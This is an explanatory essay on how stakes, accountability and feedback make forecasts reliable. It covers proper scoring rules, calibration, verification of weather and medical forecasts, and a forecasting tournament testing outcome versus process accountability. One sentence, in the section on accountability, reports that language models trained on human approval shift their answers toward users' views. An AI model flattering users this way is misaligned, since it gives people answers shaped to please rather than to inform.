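# How stake and accountability make estimates reliable, and whether language model forecasts can share that property

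## What stake, accountability and feedback can do for an estimate

An estimate is a stated number or probability for something not yet known, and a forecast is an estimate about the future. Most large decisions rest on estimates that somebody else made. A lender using a credit rating or a farmer using a rain forecast cannot check the number before acting on it, so they consider who made it. Many people believe that those who answer for their estimates, learn how they turned out, or lose something when wrong give better estimates than those who do none of these. Meteorologists, statisticians, psychologists and economists have tested parts of that belief for decades. The belief now also matters for language models, programs trained on large bodies of text, which will produce a probability for almost anything and usually have nothing at stake.

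Suppose a town closes its only bridge for repairs, and someone asks whether it will reopen by the first of June. Three people answer "70 percent". A tourist answers on the last day of her stay and will never hear what happened. An engineer at the roads office answers in a forecast that the office will later score and publish. A shopkeeper across the river has bet 500 dollars at even odds that the bridge will open in time. If all three know the same facts, their answers are equally useful, but most listeners would still rather rely on the engineer or the shopkeeper.

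The shopkeeper has a stake, which is something an estimator gains or loses depending on how the estimate turns out. The engineer has accountability, which means she expects to answer to someone for her estimate and may face consequences. Her superiors can judge how accurate her estimates were (outcome accountability) or how she reached them, whatever the result (process accountability). Both she and the shopkeeper will also get outcome feedback, which means they will later learn what happened.

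Stake, accountability and feedback can each occur alone, though people don't usually distinguish them in everyday talk. A man who writes down a guess at tomorrow's temperature every evening and reads the thermometer the next day gets feedback, but he has no stake and answers to nobody. An analyst who must defend her method before a committee, but changes jobs before the event, has accountability without feedback. She has no stake in the outcome either, because her career depends on what the committee thinks of the method. A saver who overrates a fund in his pension plan has a stake, because he bears the loss for decades, but he answers to no one and may never find out which of his judgements caused it.

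### How consequences might improve an estimate

Having a stake in an estimate may lead people to put more effort into it. The statistician Leonard Savage thought that large swings in an expert's wealth would move the expert to "reflect hard and well before answering". He discussed this in the last section of a 1971 paper on eliciting probabilities. Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, reprints long passages of that section with a commentary. More effort helps only where reflection or inquiry can uncover something relevant. The engineer can get information by telephoning the contractor, but no inquiry will help a gambler predict a fair roulette wheel.

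Someone can work hard on an estimate and still misreport it. The engineer may believe 70 percent and publish 50 to stay out of trouble, or 95 to sound decisive. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, described the same problem in weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that a forecaster who faces an arbitrary scoring system can ignore it or can let it "do the forecasting for him" by hedging, because working out which forecast scores well is often easier than working out the weather. Whether a consequence makes reports more or less honest therefore depends on the rule behind it.

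People need feedback to learn from error, though they don't necessarily need to suffer a loss. Mellers, Stone and colleagues note in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) that delayed, misleading or missing feedback restricts learning. Savage reported that people who had tried frequent practice with scoring generally felt it helped them reach their own probabilities faster and more exactly. He added that this effect would be hard to test by experiment and hard even to state precisely.

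Consequences can also select better estimators without improving anyone. Bettors who keep losing run out of money, and clients drop advisers whose track record, the scored history of their past estimates, is poor. Savage's crude rule for clients was that, until they know more, they should employ the expert whose past opinions, applied to their affairs, would have earned them the most. He added that the rule is silly when there is little past experience to go on and empty when there is none. The client must then choose between a well finder with a hazel fork, whom the whole neighbourhood believes infallible, and a professor of geology who has never helped anyone to find a well.

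Selecting forecasters by their records works only if accuracy persists, since otherwise last year's winner was just lucky. Mellers and colleagues found that accuracy did persist among 743 participants who forecast 199 world events over two years. Selection does not require the source of an estimate to have any motive. In a passage on choosing between experts that Sono quotes, Savage defined an expert as "a mechanism, possibly with human components, generating numbers" for the client to use in place of his own. One can pick the best of ten thermometers by its record, for example, even though thermometers have no motives.

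The last effect is on the person who relies on the estimate. Consequences can give that person grounds for trust and someone to hold responsible. A geologist who buys shares in a company that is drilling a well shows that he expects the well to be profitable. The purchase is evidence of his sincerity, but it adds nothing to what he knows about the rock. A penalty clause holds a builder responsible for a promised completion date by making him owe the client money if the work runs late. The client benefits from the clause even if it did not make the date more accurate.

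### Rules that reward an honest report

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a technical report whose final 2007 version became the standard reference, traces the general idea back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Rational Decisions*, a 1951 lecture printed in 1952, Good suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such rules grew during the 1970s into a principled way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

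The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Brier summed the squares over all possible outcomes, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, and some later studies do the same. A forecast of 75 percent for an event that happened scores 0.125 in the tournament that Mellers and colleagues describe, but 0.0625 on the single scale, which omits the doubling. The figures below use the single scale unless otherwise noted.

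The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes a few lines. Let the engineer believe that the bridge will open with probability p, and let her report r. With probability p it opens and she loses (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it stays shut and she loses r². Her expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

She cannot change p(1 − p), since it depends only on her belief. The other term, (r − p)², is zero if she reports r = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes her expected loss. If her belief is 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. Rounding up to 0.9 to sound surer raises the expected loss to 0.25, an increase equal to the square of the 0.2 she added.

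Charging the forecaster the absolute error, the gap between her report and the outcome, looks just as reasonable but encourages her to exaggerate. If she believes the event has probability p and reports r, her expected loss is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. This is a straight line in r, so her best report is always at one end of the scale. With a belief of 0.7, she expects to lose 0.42 if she reports it honestly and 0.30 if she reports 1. She therefore does best to report certainty whenever she thinks the event more likely than not. Paying her in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened creates the same incentive on a yes-or-no question, and Gneiting and Raftery reject this "linear score" as improper despite its intuitive appeal.

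In a laboratory experiment that Bessler (1989) reported, subjects made forecasts under an improper scoring rule. A screening test had admitted only people who valued money in simple proportion to its amount. Over many periods the subjects exploited the rule, as the theory predicts, though inexperienced subjects could miss the best strategy at first. An office that adopts an improper rule may therefore see honest reports for a while and conclude that the rule is harmless.

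Counting hits is weaker in another way. If the engineer earns one point whenever the outcome she called likelier happens, she scores the same whether she reported 51 percent or 99 percent. Gneiting and Raftery class this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report maximizes her expected score, but so does a careless one on the same side of 50 percent as her actual estimate.

The Brier score is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a graph shows what they have in common. If losses are counted as negative scores, a forecaster who honestly reports her belief p has an expected score of −p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is a curve that is zero at both ends and falls to −0.25 in the middle. If she reports 0.9 whatever she believes, her expected scores lie on the straight line tangent to the curve at 0.9. Because the curve bends upwards, the line is below it everywhere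 else, so for any other belief she would expect a better score from an honest report. At a belief of 0.7, the curve is at −0.21 and the line at −0.25, the negatives of the two losses worked out earlier. John McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 characterised proper rules this way. Gneiting and Raftery show rigorously that, apart from some technical conditions, every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve and every such curve yields a strictly proper rule.

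The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected score of −0.61 for reporting 0.7 and −0.76 for reporting 0.9. The main difference is that the log score penalizes confident errors more heavily. A forecaster who gave 90 percent to an event that didn't happen gets a Brier loss of 0.81 and a log score of −2.30. At 99 percent, the Brier loss is 0.98 and the log score is −4.61. At 100 percent, the Brier loss reaches its maximum of 1, while the log score is minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

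Whether that severity is a merit depends on who will use the forecast. Suppose each user takes a precaution when the probability passes some threshold, which depends on how burdensome the precaution is compared with the loss it prevents. The threshold for carrying an umbrella is lower than the one for evacuating a town. Gneiting and Raftery, building on a result that Mark Schervish published in 1989, show that a proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted total of such users' losses. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives more and more weight to thresholds as they approach 0 or 1, so it suits people who must act on remote dangers or near-certainties.

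### Calibration and discrimination

A single score combines several qualities, of which calibration and discrimination matter most here. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast of rain. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Meteorologists draw finer distinctions. Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, a set of training slides from Environment Canada, treats reliability (another word for calibration), resolution, sharpness and discrimination as separate properties.

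The table compares three invented forecasters over the same ten days. Rain fell on three of the first five days and on none of the last five.

| Forecaster | Report, days 1–5 (3 wet) | Report, days 6–10 (0 wet) | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | No | 0.21 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.0 | Yes | Yes | 0.12 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | No | Yes | 0.17 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but almost useless for planning a picnic, because the forecast is the same every day. Brier made the same point with ten real forecasts from a period that also had three wet occasions. On his doubled scale, the real forecasts scored 0.19, while repeating the base rate of 0.3 each time would have scored 0.42. He wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, and that one must also know how often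 they approach 0 or 1.

Forecaster C exaggerates but still beats A. A recipient who has C's track record can correct the exaggeration by reading 0.9 as 0.6 and 0.1 as 0, which turns C's forecasts into B's. No correction to A's reports can separate the wet days from the dry ones. Savage's "perfect fool" is the extreme case, an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually occurs and to nothing else. This expert is as useful as an omniscient one if the client knows to reverse the answers. But once the expert suspects that the client is correcting the reports, the two are "on the escalator to perdition", in the words that Sono quotes, because the expert shades the next report to offset the correction and the client then corrects for the shading.

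Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. An honest and well-informed forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.25 on events with an even chance and less than 0.05 on events with a 95 percent chance, so a mediocre forecaster in a desert can score better than an excellent one on a stormy coast. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. The usual remedy is a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference such as the local climate. Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging fades as independent forecasts accumulate.

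### Where a scoring rule stops

The proof of propriety assumes that a forecaster cares only about the expected score. The engineer may care about other things too. If she can earn a 50-dollar bonus for accuracy but her promotion depends on a superior who wants to hear an early date, the scoring rule affects only the bonus. Even a forecaster with no outside interests may misreport her belief if she dislikes risk. Suppose she owns nothing else, receives 100 dollars minus 100 times her Brier score, and values money by its square root, so that each further dollar means less to her. If her belief is 0.7, her best report is about 0.65, because moving towards the middle narrows the gap between her good and bad results.

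Savage saw that larger payments make people think harder but also increase this kind of distortion. He hoped to manage this with small or even purely symbolic payments on top of an ordinary fee. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* is stricter, requiring one to know everything that drives a person's attitude to uncertainty before using a proper rule to elicit that person's belief. Few offices that score their forecasters could meet that requirement, and the practical case for proper rules depends on small payments causing only small distortions.

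A scoring rule can also lead a forecaster to report her belief honestly without making that belief accurate. If repairs of this kind finish on time in two cases out of ten, an engineer who sincerely reports 0.7 has a true expected loss of 0.41, compared with 0.16 if she had reported 0.2. Members of the Weather Bureau met a milder version of this problem when they began to score their six-hour rain forecasts. Brier thought some of the early criticism of the method came from disillusionment at finding how seldom anyone could predict rain with much certainty. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain followed no more than half of those that put its probability at 80 percent or higher. A forecaster who sees such figures can adjust, but the adjustment comes from the feedback and her own work.

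Scoring rules barely penalize misreporting of very small probabilities. Someone who believes that a disaster has one chance in a thousand, but reports one in a million, loses about a millionth of a point in expected Brier score. The expected loss under the log score is about 0.006, which is larger but still hardly a deterrent. Savage doubted that any cash scheme could draw out sincere opinions about events this rare, because with a payment large enough to matter, the expert's attitude to risk would affect the answer.

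An estimate can prevent the outcome that would have tested it. If a company will drill a well regardless of what its geologist thinks, it can offer him shares in the well at various prices and infer his opinion from what he buys. If it drills only on his advice, and he advises against it, nobody finds out whether there was oil. Savage called the phenomenon ubiquitous: a hospital cannot learn how an operation would have gone if the surgeon never performed it, and a college cannot learn how a rejected student would have done. An adviser in that position can carry heavy responsibility even though his advice against acting is never scored.

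Finally, a bet need not reward accuracy. The shopkeeper's wager at even odds looks attractive to anyone who puts the chance above one half, whether at 55 percent or 70. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, have the same feature. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give the case of a forecaster who says 0.9 when the price is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6. The price is much closer to the truth than her forecast, yet she gains on average because she pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60. They also construct cases in which a forecaster more accurate than the market bets by a sensible-looking formula and loses on average.

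How a consequence affects an estimate depends on who bears the loss when the estimate is wrong, when the outcome becomes known, if ever, and what rule links the outcome to the loss. The loss may fall on the estimator, an employer or only the person who relied on the estimate. The rule matters because the same error can bring the engineer a penalty equal to the squared gap between estimate and outcome, the shopkeeper a loss of 500 dollars and the tourist no loss.

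## Weather forecasters and doctors: what quick feedback does

Few estimators get feedback as fast or as often as weather forecasters. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 30 percent knows by tomorrow night whether it rained, and by then has made another forecast of the same kind. The United States Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, has included rain probabilities in its public forecasts nationwide since 1965. Some of its forecasters and some of the public resisted at first.

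*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) described three experiments with working forecasters at American weather offices. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) drew on both routine and experimental forecasts and concluded that forecasters can state well-calibrated probabilities. According to *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008), the official rain forecasts in the 1977 paper's sample had a skill score of about 31 percent, meaning that their Brier score was about 31 percent lower than it would have been if the forecasters had given the average frequency of rain every day.

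### Checking a forecast against a rain gauge

Before meteorologists can check a rain forecast, a process they call verification, they must agree on what counts as rain and on where and when it has to fall. The chance of rain at one gauge, for example, is usually lower than the chance of rain somewhere in the surrounding county. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports an experiment with both kinds of forecast.

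Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked official forecasts against the weather recorded at 734 stations across the contiguous United States. They collected the forecasts every day from November 2008 to October 2010. Each official forecast covered a fixed 12 hours, which on the East Coast in winter ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. They added up each station's hourly readings for those hours and recorded rain if the total was measurable. They discarded days with fewer than 21 hourly readings and days on which the hourly and daily totals differed by more than a tenth of an inch, which left about 1.4 million pairs of official forecast and outcome.

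The mean Brier score of such a collection splits into three parts:

mean Brier score = variance of the outcomes + calibration error − resolution

If it rains on a fraction f of all days, the variance is f(1 − f), which no forecaster can change. The calibration error is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the frequency of rain after it. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and f, so it is large when the forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones. For forecaster C in the earlier table, the sum is 0.21 + 0.05 − 0.09 = 0.17.

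In the cool half of the year, official next-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.090 against an outcome variance of 0.170, which is a skill score of 47 percent. Skill fell to 33 percent for forecasts made three days ahead. Resolution accounted for most of the performance, and calibration error was small by comparison.

Calibration was good but not perfect. Bickel and colleagues found that, for next-day forecasts in the warm months, forecasts of 10 and 90 percent matched the observed frequencies within the margin of chance, and forecasts of 20 and 30 percent came very close. When forecasters gave a 40 to 80 percent chance of rain, it fell somewhat more often than they had stated, and adding five percentage points would have improved the match. Most official probabilities failed a strict statistical test, but with this many forecasts such a test detects even small errors.

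Official forecasts also tended to understate the chance of rain. In the warm months, the average forecast three days ahead gave a 15.8 percent chance of rain, but rain fell 21.9 percent of the time. Part of that gap may have arisen because the Weather Service generally did not display chances of 10 percent or less, and the researchers counted every blank as zero.

### Rain on television

Commercial forecasters can also see quickly whether it rained. Bickel and Kim studied forecasts from the website of The Weather Channel, an American cable network, for 42 places from November 2004 to January 2006. The site kept no archive, so they copied its forecasts every day and collected 169,163. Most same-day forecasts of 40 percent or more were well calibrated, but when the site gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5 percent of the time.

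The statistician Nate Silver attributed the Weather Channel's bias toward predicting rain to its viewers' reactions. In a passage from his book *The Signal and the Noise* that a commenter reproduced on the economics site Econlib, he argued that viewers curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the channel, told Silver that if the forecast "has zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble".

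Bickel and Kim, who had worked closely with Rose to understand the process, suspected that the editing software caused the errors. The channel's forecasters edited a description rather than the probability itself, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. It apparently treated all probabilities below 30 percent as "dry" and nearly equivalent. Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to fix software whose errors its viewers prefer.

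The evidence is firmer that the audience influenced another habit. The channel avoided forecasts of 50 percent because it believed people would read them as an admission of ignorance. In the later, larger data set, its most common forecast for eight days ahead in the warm months was 60 percent, although rain fell on only about 22 percent of days. Bickel and colleagues judged that the policy degraded the forecasts. Feedback could not have corrected this, because the channel was choosing its numbers based on how viewers would interpret them.

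By then the wet bias had shrunk. Next-day forecasts overstated the frequency of rain by an average of 3.4 percentage points in the first study and by about 1.8 points in 2008–2010. In the Northeast, according to a table by Bickel and colleagues, rain followed 17 percent of the forecasts that gave it a 20 percent chance. That figure pools forecasts from one to nine days ahead, so it is not comparable with the 5.5 percent. The Weather Service still did better. In the same region, where the two providers' forecast periods matched, its next-day skill score in the cool months was 50 percent and the channel's was 44 percent.

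Local stations had a worse reputation. The World (2013) reported that J. Eggleston of northwest Missouri and his fifth-grade daughter, Stefanie, recorded the 10 p.m. newscasts on all their local networks for seven months and also noted the official forecasts. Silver wrote that when a Kansas City meteorologist in their study announced a 100 percent chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time. According to a blog post that McGinnis quoted on a weather forum, the stations' forecasts for the next day were right about 85 percent of the time, while always predicting no rain would have been right 86.3 percent of the time. The hit rate alone is weak evidence of incompetence, because a station that announces rain whenever the chance reaches 30 percent, to keep its viewers from getting wet, accepts that it will be wrong on many of those days.

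Not all broadcasters overstate the chance of rain. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) evaluated two Oklahoma City media sources that published rain probabilities up to seven days ahead. Both understated the chance of rain, and rain fell on about 12 percent of the days for which they had forecast no chance of it. In one source's seven-day-ahead forecasts, rain was slightly more frequent after a forecast of zero than after a forecast of 20 percent. Viewers in Oklahoma presumably dislike unexpected rain too, so viewers' anger cannot by itself determine which way a station errs.

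### How many forecasts reveal an error

Suppose a forecaster often says 80 percent, and her employer wants to know whether rain follows 80 percent of the time or only 70. The employer can learn very little from one such forecast. If he thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, a wet day raises the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 53 percent, and a dry day lowers it to 40. He can't learn much more from ten such forecasts, because even if the true rate is 70 percent, it will rain on at least eight of the ten days 38 percent of the time.

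Bickel and Kim used a standard test. If a forecaster states a well-calibrated probability f on N independent occasions, the observed frequency should fall, 99 percent of the time, within

f ± 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N).

With 100 forecasts of 80 percent, this range runs from just under 70 percent to just over 90, so a frequency of 70 percent still passes. It fails from 107 forecasts onwards. Even then the employer will catch a forecaster whose true rate is 70 percent only about half the time, since her observed frequency is about as likely to come out above 70 as below it. An employer who wants to be right 95 percent of the time, whichever rate is true, needs

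N = [1.645 × (√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1]² ≈ 200 forecasts,

and should then decide for the higher rate if rain followed more than about 75 percent of them.

Collecting 200 forecasts of the same probability takes a long time. In a little over 14 months, The Weather Channel issued 606 same-day forecasts of 80 percent for the 42 places, or about 14 for each. At that rate, a forecaster covering a single city would need more than 15 years to reach 200. Adding neighbouring cities only partly solves this, because the calculation assumes independent outcomes and a single storm can bring rain to all of them.

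Larger errors show up after far fewer forecasts. If it rains only 5.5 percent of the time when the stated chance is 20 percent, about 50 forecasts are enough to reveal the error by the same 99 percent test. The Weather Channel had issued 4,930 same-day forecasts with a stated 20 percent chance of rain, so anyone who tallied them would have seen the problem.

### Seeing the outcome and seeing the tally

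A forecaster who gets only outcome feedback learns, for example, that it rained on Tuesday. Calibration feedback groups the outcomes by the forecast she gave, so she might learn that it rained on 6 percent of the days to which she gave a 20 percent chance. She could work out that percentage from the outcomes herself, but only if she kept a record of her forecasts and went back to it.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback with feedback on calibration, on resolution and on the covariance between forecasts and outcomes. Subjects made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback improved their calibration and reduced overforecasting, the tendency to give probabilities that are too high on average. *Training to Improve Calibration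 and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) likewise found that feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence.

Seeing outcomes alone can sometimes help forecasters. In a stock-price experiment by Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), calibration improved even among subjects who received only simple outcome feedback, though their skill did not. Skill improved among subjects who saw outcomes in the same format as the forecasting task, and among those who received an accuracy score with detailed calibration information. How outcomes are presented therefore seems to matter, as well as whether people see them.

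In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, Bolger and Önkal-Atay observed that most studies find overconfidence, which grows with the difficulty of the task and has been hard to correct through feedback. Laboratory training has often been brief, with little retesting, so it is poor evidence of lasting improvement. Field studies from the mid-1980s are more encouraging, since calibration feedback helped weather forecasters who were doing their ordinary work.

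### Doctors and pneumonia

Doctors also judge the same kind of case repeatedly, but experience has not always made their probabilities accurate. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009), a reprint of a 1981 study, examined physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to differences in how well symptoms predicted it and appeared to use the base rate correctly. Their trouble was therefore mainly with calibration, and less with telling likely cases from unlikely ones.

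If missing a case of pneumonia does more harm than treating a patient who doesn't have it, doctors have reason to treat at a low probability, but not to overstate that probability. Suppose a missed case does harm m and a needless treatment does harm c. A doctor who puts the probability of pneumonia at p should treat when pm is greater than (1 − p)c, or when p is above c/(c + m). If a missed case is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10 percent, so the doctor can honestly say "15 percent" and still treat.

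Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* found that most physicians appeared to use such thresholds, though the thresholds differed widely between physicians. This suggests that the consequences of error influenced how doctors acted on their probability estimates, but they may also have inflated the estimates themselves. A doctor may state a higher number to justify an X-ray, or because a missed case could lead to a lawsuit.

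A reasoning error could produce the same pattern without any such motive. In *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead reported that doctors misused normal findings in patients with acute cough. A normal finding can be evidence against disease, and a doctor who overlooks it will overestimate the chance of disease. The possible causes they discussed included how hard it is to think about problems that are absent and patients' own emphasis on what is wrong with them.

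People learn from outcomes most easily when similar cases recur often, the outcomes are clear and known quickly, and someone compares them with the stated probabilities. Doctors in a busy clinic see many patients with coughs, but the outcomes are less clear than a rain gauge reading, because a patient who recovers on antibiotics may never have had pneumonia, and one who gets worse may go elsewhere. The physicians in *Two Studies* were also more likely to order an X-ray for patients to whom they gave a higher probability of pneumonia, so a doctor in ordinary practice learns most about patients already suspected of having it. Those X-rays could still reveal an overestimate, but only if the doctor had written down the probabilities and counted the results.

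The comparison between forecasters and doctors cannot establish that feedback made forecasters accurate or that its absence made doctors inaccurate, because the two groups differ in other ways. Forecasters work with computer guidance and state probabilities every day. Doctors face different consequences for their errors and may have less practice in putting a number on a diagnosis. Comparing the Weather Service with The Weather Channel holds the profession and the weather roughly constant, but the two still differ in their software, display rules and audience. Researchers have to assign a condition at random to isolate its effect, as the organisers of a later forecasting tournament did with accountability.

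## A ten-month tournament that tested accountability for results and for reasoning

In laboratory studies of accountability, psychologists usually tell some subjects that they will have to explain their judgments to someone, and let the others answer in private. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It tends to help people who hear about it before they commit to a view, who do not know what their audience thinks, and who expect that audience to care about accuracy and how they reasoned.

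An audience's views matter because the easiest way to satisfy an audience is to agree with it. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested a model in which people cope with accountability in three ways. If the engineer from the bridge example knows that the mayor expects an early reopening, she can avoid an argument by raising her estimate from 70 percent to 85 percent. If she doesn't know what the mayor thinks, she has to prepare for objections from both sides, so she examines the evidence more carefully. If she has already announced 70 percent, she puts her effort into justifying that number. Language models trained on people's approval can also shift their answers towards their users' views.

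Professionals can conform too, as students do in laboratory experiments. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, found that accountability can lead professionals to stress information that the people they answer to will accept, even when other information is more accurate.

### Why many researchers preferred process accountability

Most of the early experiments favoured judging people on their reasoning (process accountability) over judging them on their results (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that subjects under process accountability gave better-calibrated probabilities, searched more thoroughly for information and were less likely to keep investing in failing projects. Psychologists offered two main explanations. One is that people who fear a bad result may become too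 anxious to think flexibly, whereas those judged on their procedure know they are safe if they can defend it. The other is that process accountability directs attention to how to make a good judgment, while outcome accountability, which two of the researchers compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, does not.

Luck is another reason, since an engineer who reasoned well can still give a 70 percent chance of opening to a bridge that stays closed. People can also manipulate the results they are judged on. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how division managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted shipment dates to make profits grow steadily. A manager of intelligence analysts could do something similar by adding easy questions to the list.

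By then, American intelligence agencies leaned towards judging analysts by their process rather than their results. A 2007 directive set eight standards for analysts' reports. Seven concern matters such as sourcing, logic and consistency. The eighth is that judgments be accurate, with the reservation that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish.

In *Better Together*, 15 raters used criteria based on the directive to assess 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters were unreliable even after training, but averages over several raters were good, so the researchers recommended at least three raters per report. The standards may also be wrong. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the profession's idea of good practice came from the opinions of prominent insiders, is only loosely based on research and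 could be making analysis worse.

Patil and colleagues doubted that the laboratory results would carry over to offices. Subjects under process accountability usually did not know what their evaluators regarded as good reasoning, and that uncertainty encourages careful thought. An employee with a manual knows what the evaluators want and can simply comply. The experimenters may also have unintentionally treated the two groups differently. They generally promised the process group an interview about its thinking, which sounds respectful, while the outcome group often just got a cash bonus for being right. Almost all these experiments lasted a single session, so nobody had time to learn from results.

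### Three ways to judge a forecaster

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared accountability for results with accountability for reasoning over ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015. The experiment took place in the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Mellers and colleagues studied forecasters from earlier years of the same project, which also ran prediction markets.

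The 1,850 forecasters in the main experiment were mostly American, male and highly educated. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015, and could revise each probability until the question resolved. The organisers randomly assigned them to outcome, process or hybrid accountability, and to working alone or in a team. Accountability had similar effects on teams and on people working alone, so the results below combine the two groups.

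Forecasters in all three conditions took the same 90-minute online course. It taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before, to update their forecasts and to review their mistakes. The organisers told the outcome group to be as accurate as possible by whatever method it liked. Its members received a Brier score each time one of their questions resolved, about three times a month, and could see how they ranked. The organisers told the process group that only the quality of its reasoning would count, so bad luck on a question could not hurt anyone's score. The hybrid group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

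The process score ran from 0 to 100, with up to 50 points for behaviour. The researchers used data from the three previous years to find habits that correlated with accuracy, and chose four for people working alone: how many forecasts they made per question, how many links they put in their written explanations, how often they clicked on news stories on the site, and how many explanations they marked as especially useful. They put the four measures on a common scale, weighted them equally, and gave the lowest scorer 0 points and the highest 50. Forecasters knew the general method but not the exact measures, which made the score harder to game.

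The other half came from raters, trained forecasters in a different part of the tournament. They read the explanations without seeing the writer's name or probability and marked each from 1 to 5 for how much it helped their own forecasting and how well it applied the course. About 11 raters read each explanation on average, well above the minimum that *Better Together* recommends. The researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters, averaged the marks and again rescaled the results to run from 0 to 50.

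The process group may not have clearly understood its task. The *Appendix* to the study reproduces a feedback letter addressed to process forecasters. Its first sentence says they will be judged "on the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)", but the rest describes the process score. If the organisers sent the letter in that form, they blurred the difference between the groups, though the mistake may exist only in the reproduced copy.

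### Outcome accountability came out ahead

Chang and colleagues averaged the probabilities of everyone in each condition and scored that average for each day a question was open, across 135 questions. They used Brier's doubled scale, on which a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5. The last two rows come from a separate comparison with other forecasters.

| Comparison | Condition | Brier score of the averaged forecasts (0 to 2) |
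|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Outcome | 0.277 |
| Main experiment | Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Main experiment | Process | 0.330 |
| Separate comparison | Outcome | 0.282 |
| Separate comparison | No accountability | 0.411 |

The process group's score was about 19 percent worse than the outcome group's, a gap unlikely to be due to chance over 135 questions. The difference was smaller among individual forecasters. Process forecasters were slightly less accurate by the Brier score, but the researchers found no reliable difference when they measured error as the distance between forecast and outcome.

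The gap also grew over the season. Individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was ahead on later ones. The researchers had expected process accountability to hold people back later, but they had also expected it to help at first, because the course would protect people from common errors, and that early advantage did not appear. Individual hybrid forecasters kept pace with those in the outcome group throughout. A single laboratory session, which resembles the first week of a tournament, would not have shown most of this.

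The process group fell behind, which is odd because its members had the stronger incentive to adopt habits associated with accuracy. Forecasters in all three conditions could tick boxes to show which ideas from the course they had used, and those who ticked more boxes tended to forecast better. According to the *Appendix*, this relationship was about equally strong in each condition. Most likely, the habits were partly signs of other traits, such as curiosity. A forecaster who is curious about Ukraine will click on more news stories, but rewarding someone with points for diligence does not make her equally curious. She may also take time away from the forecast to polish her explanation.

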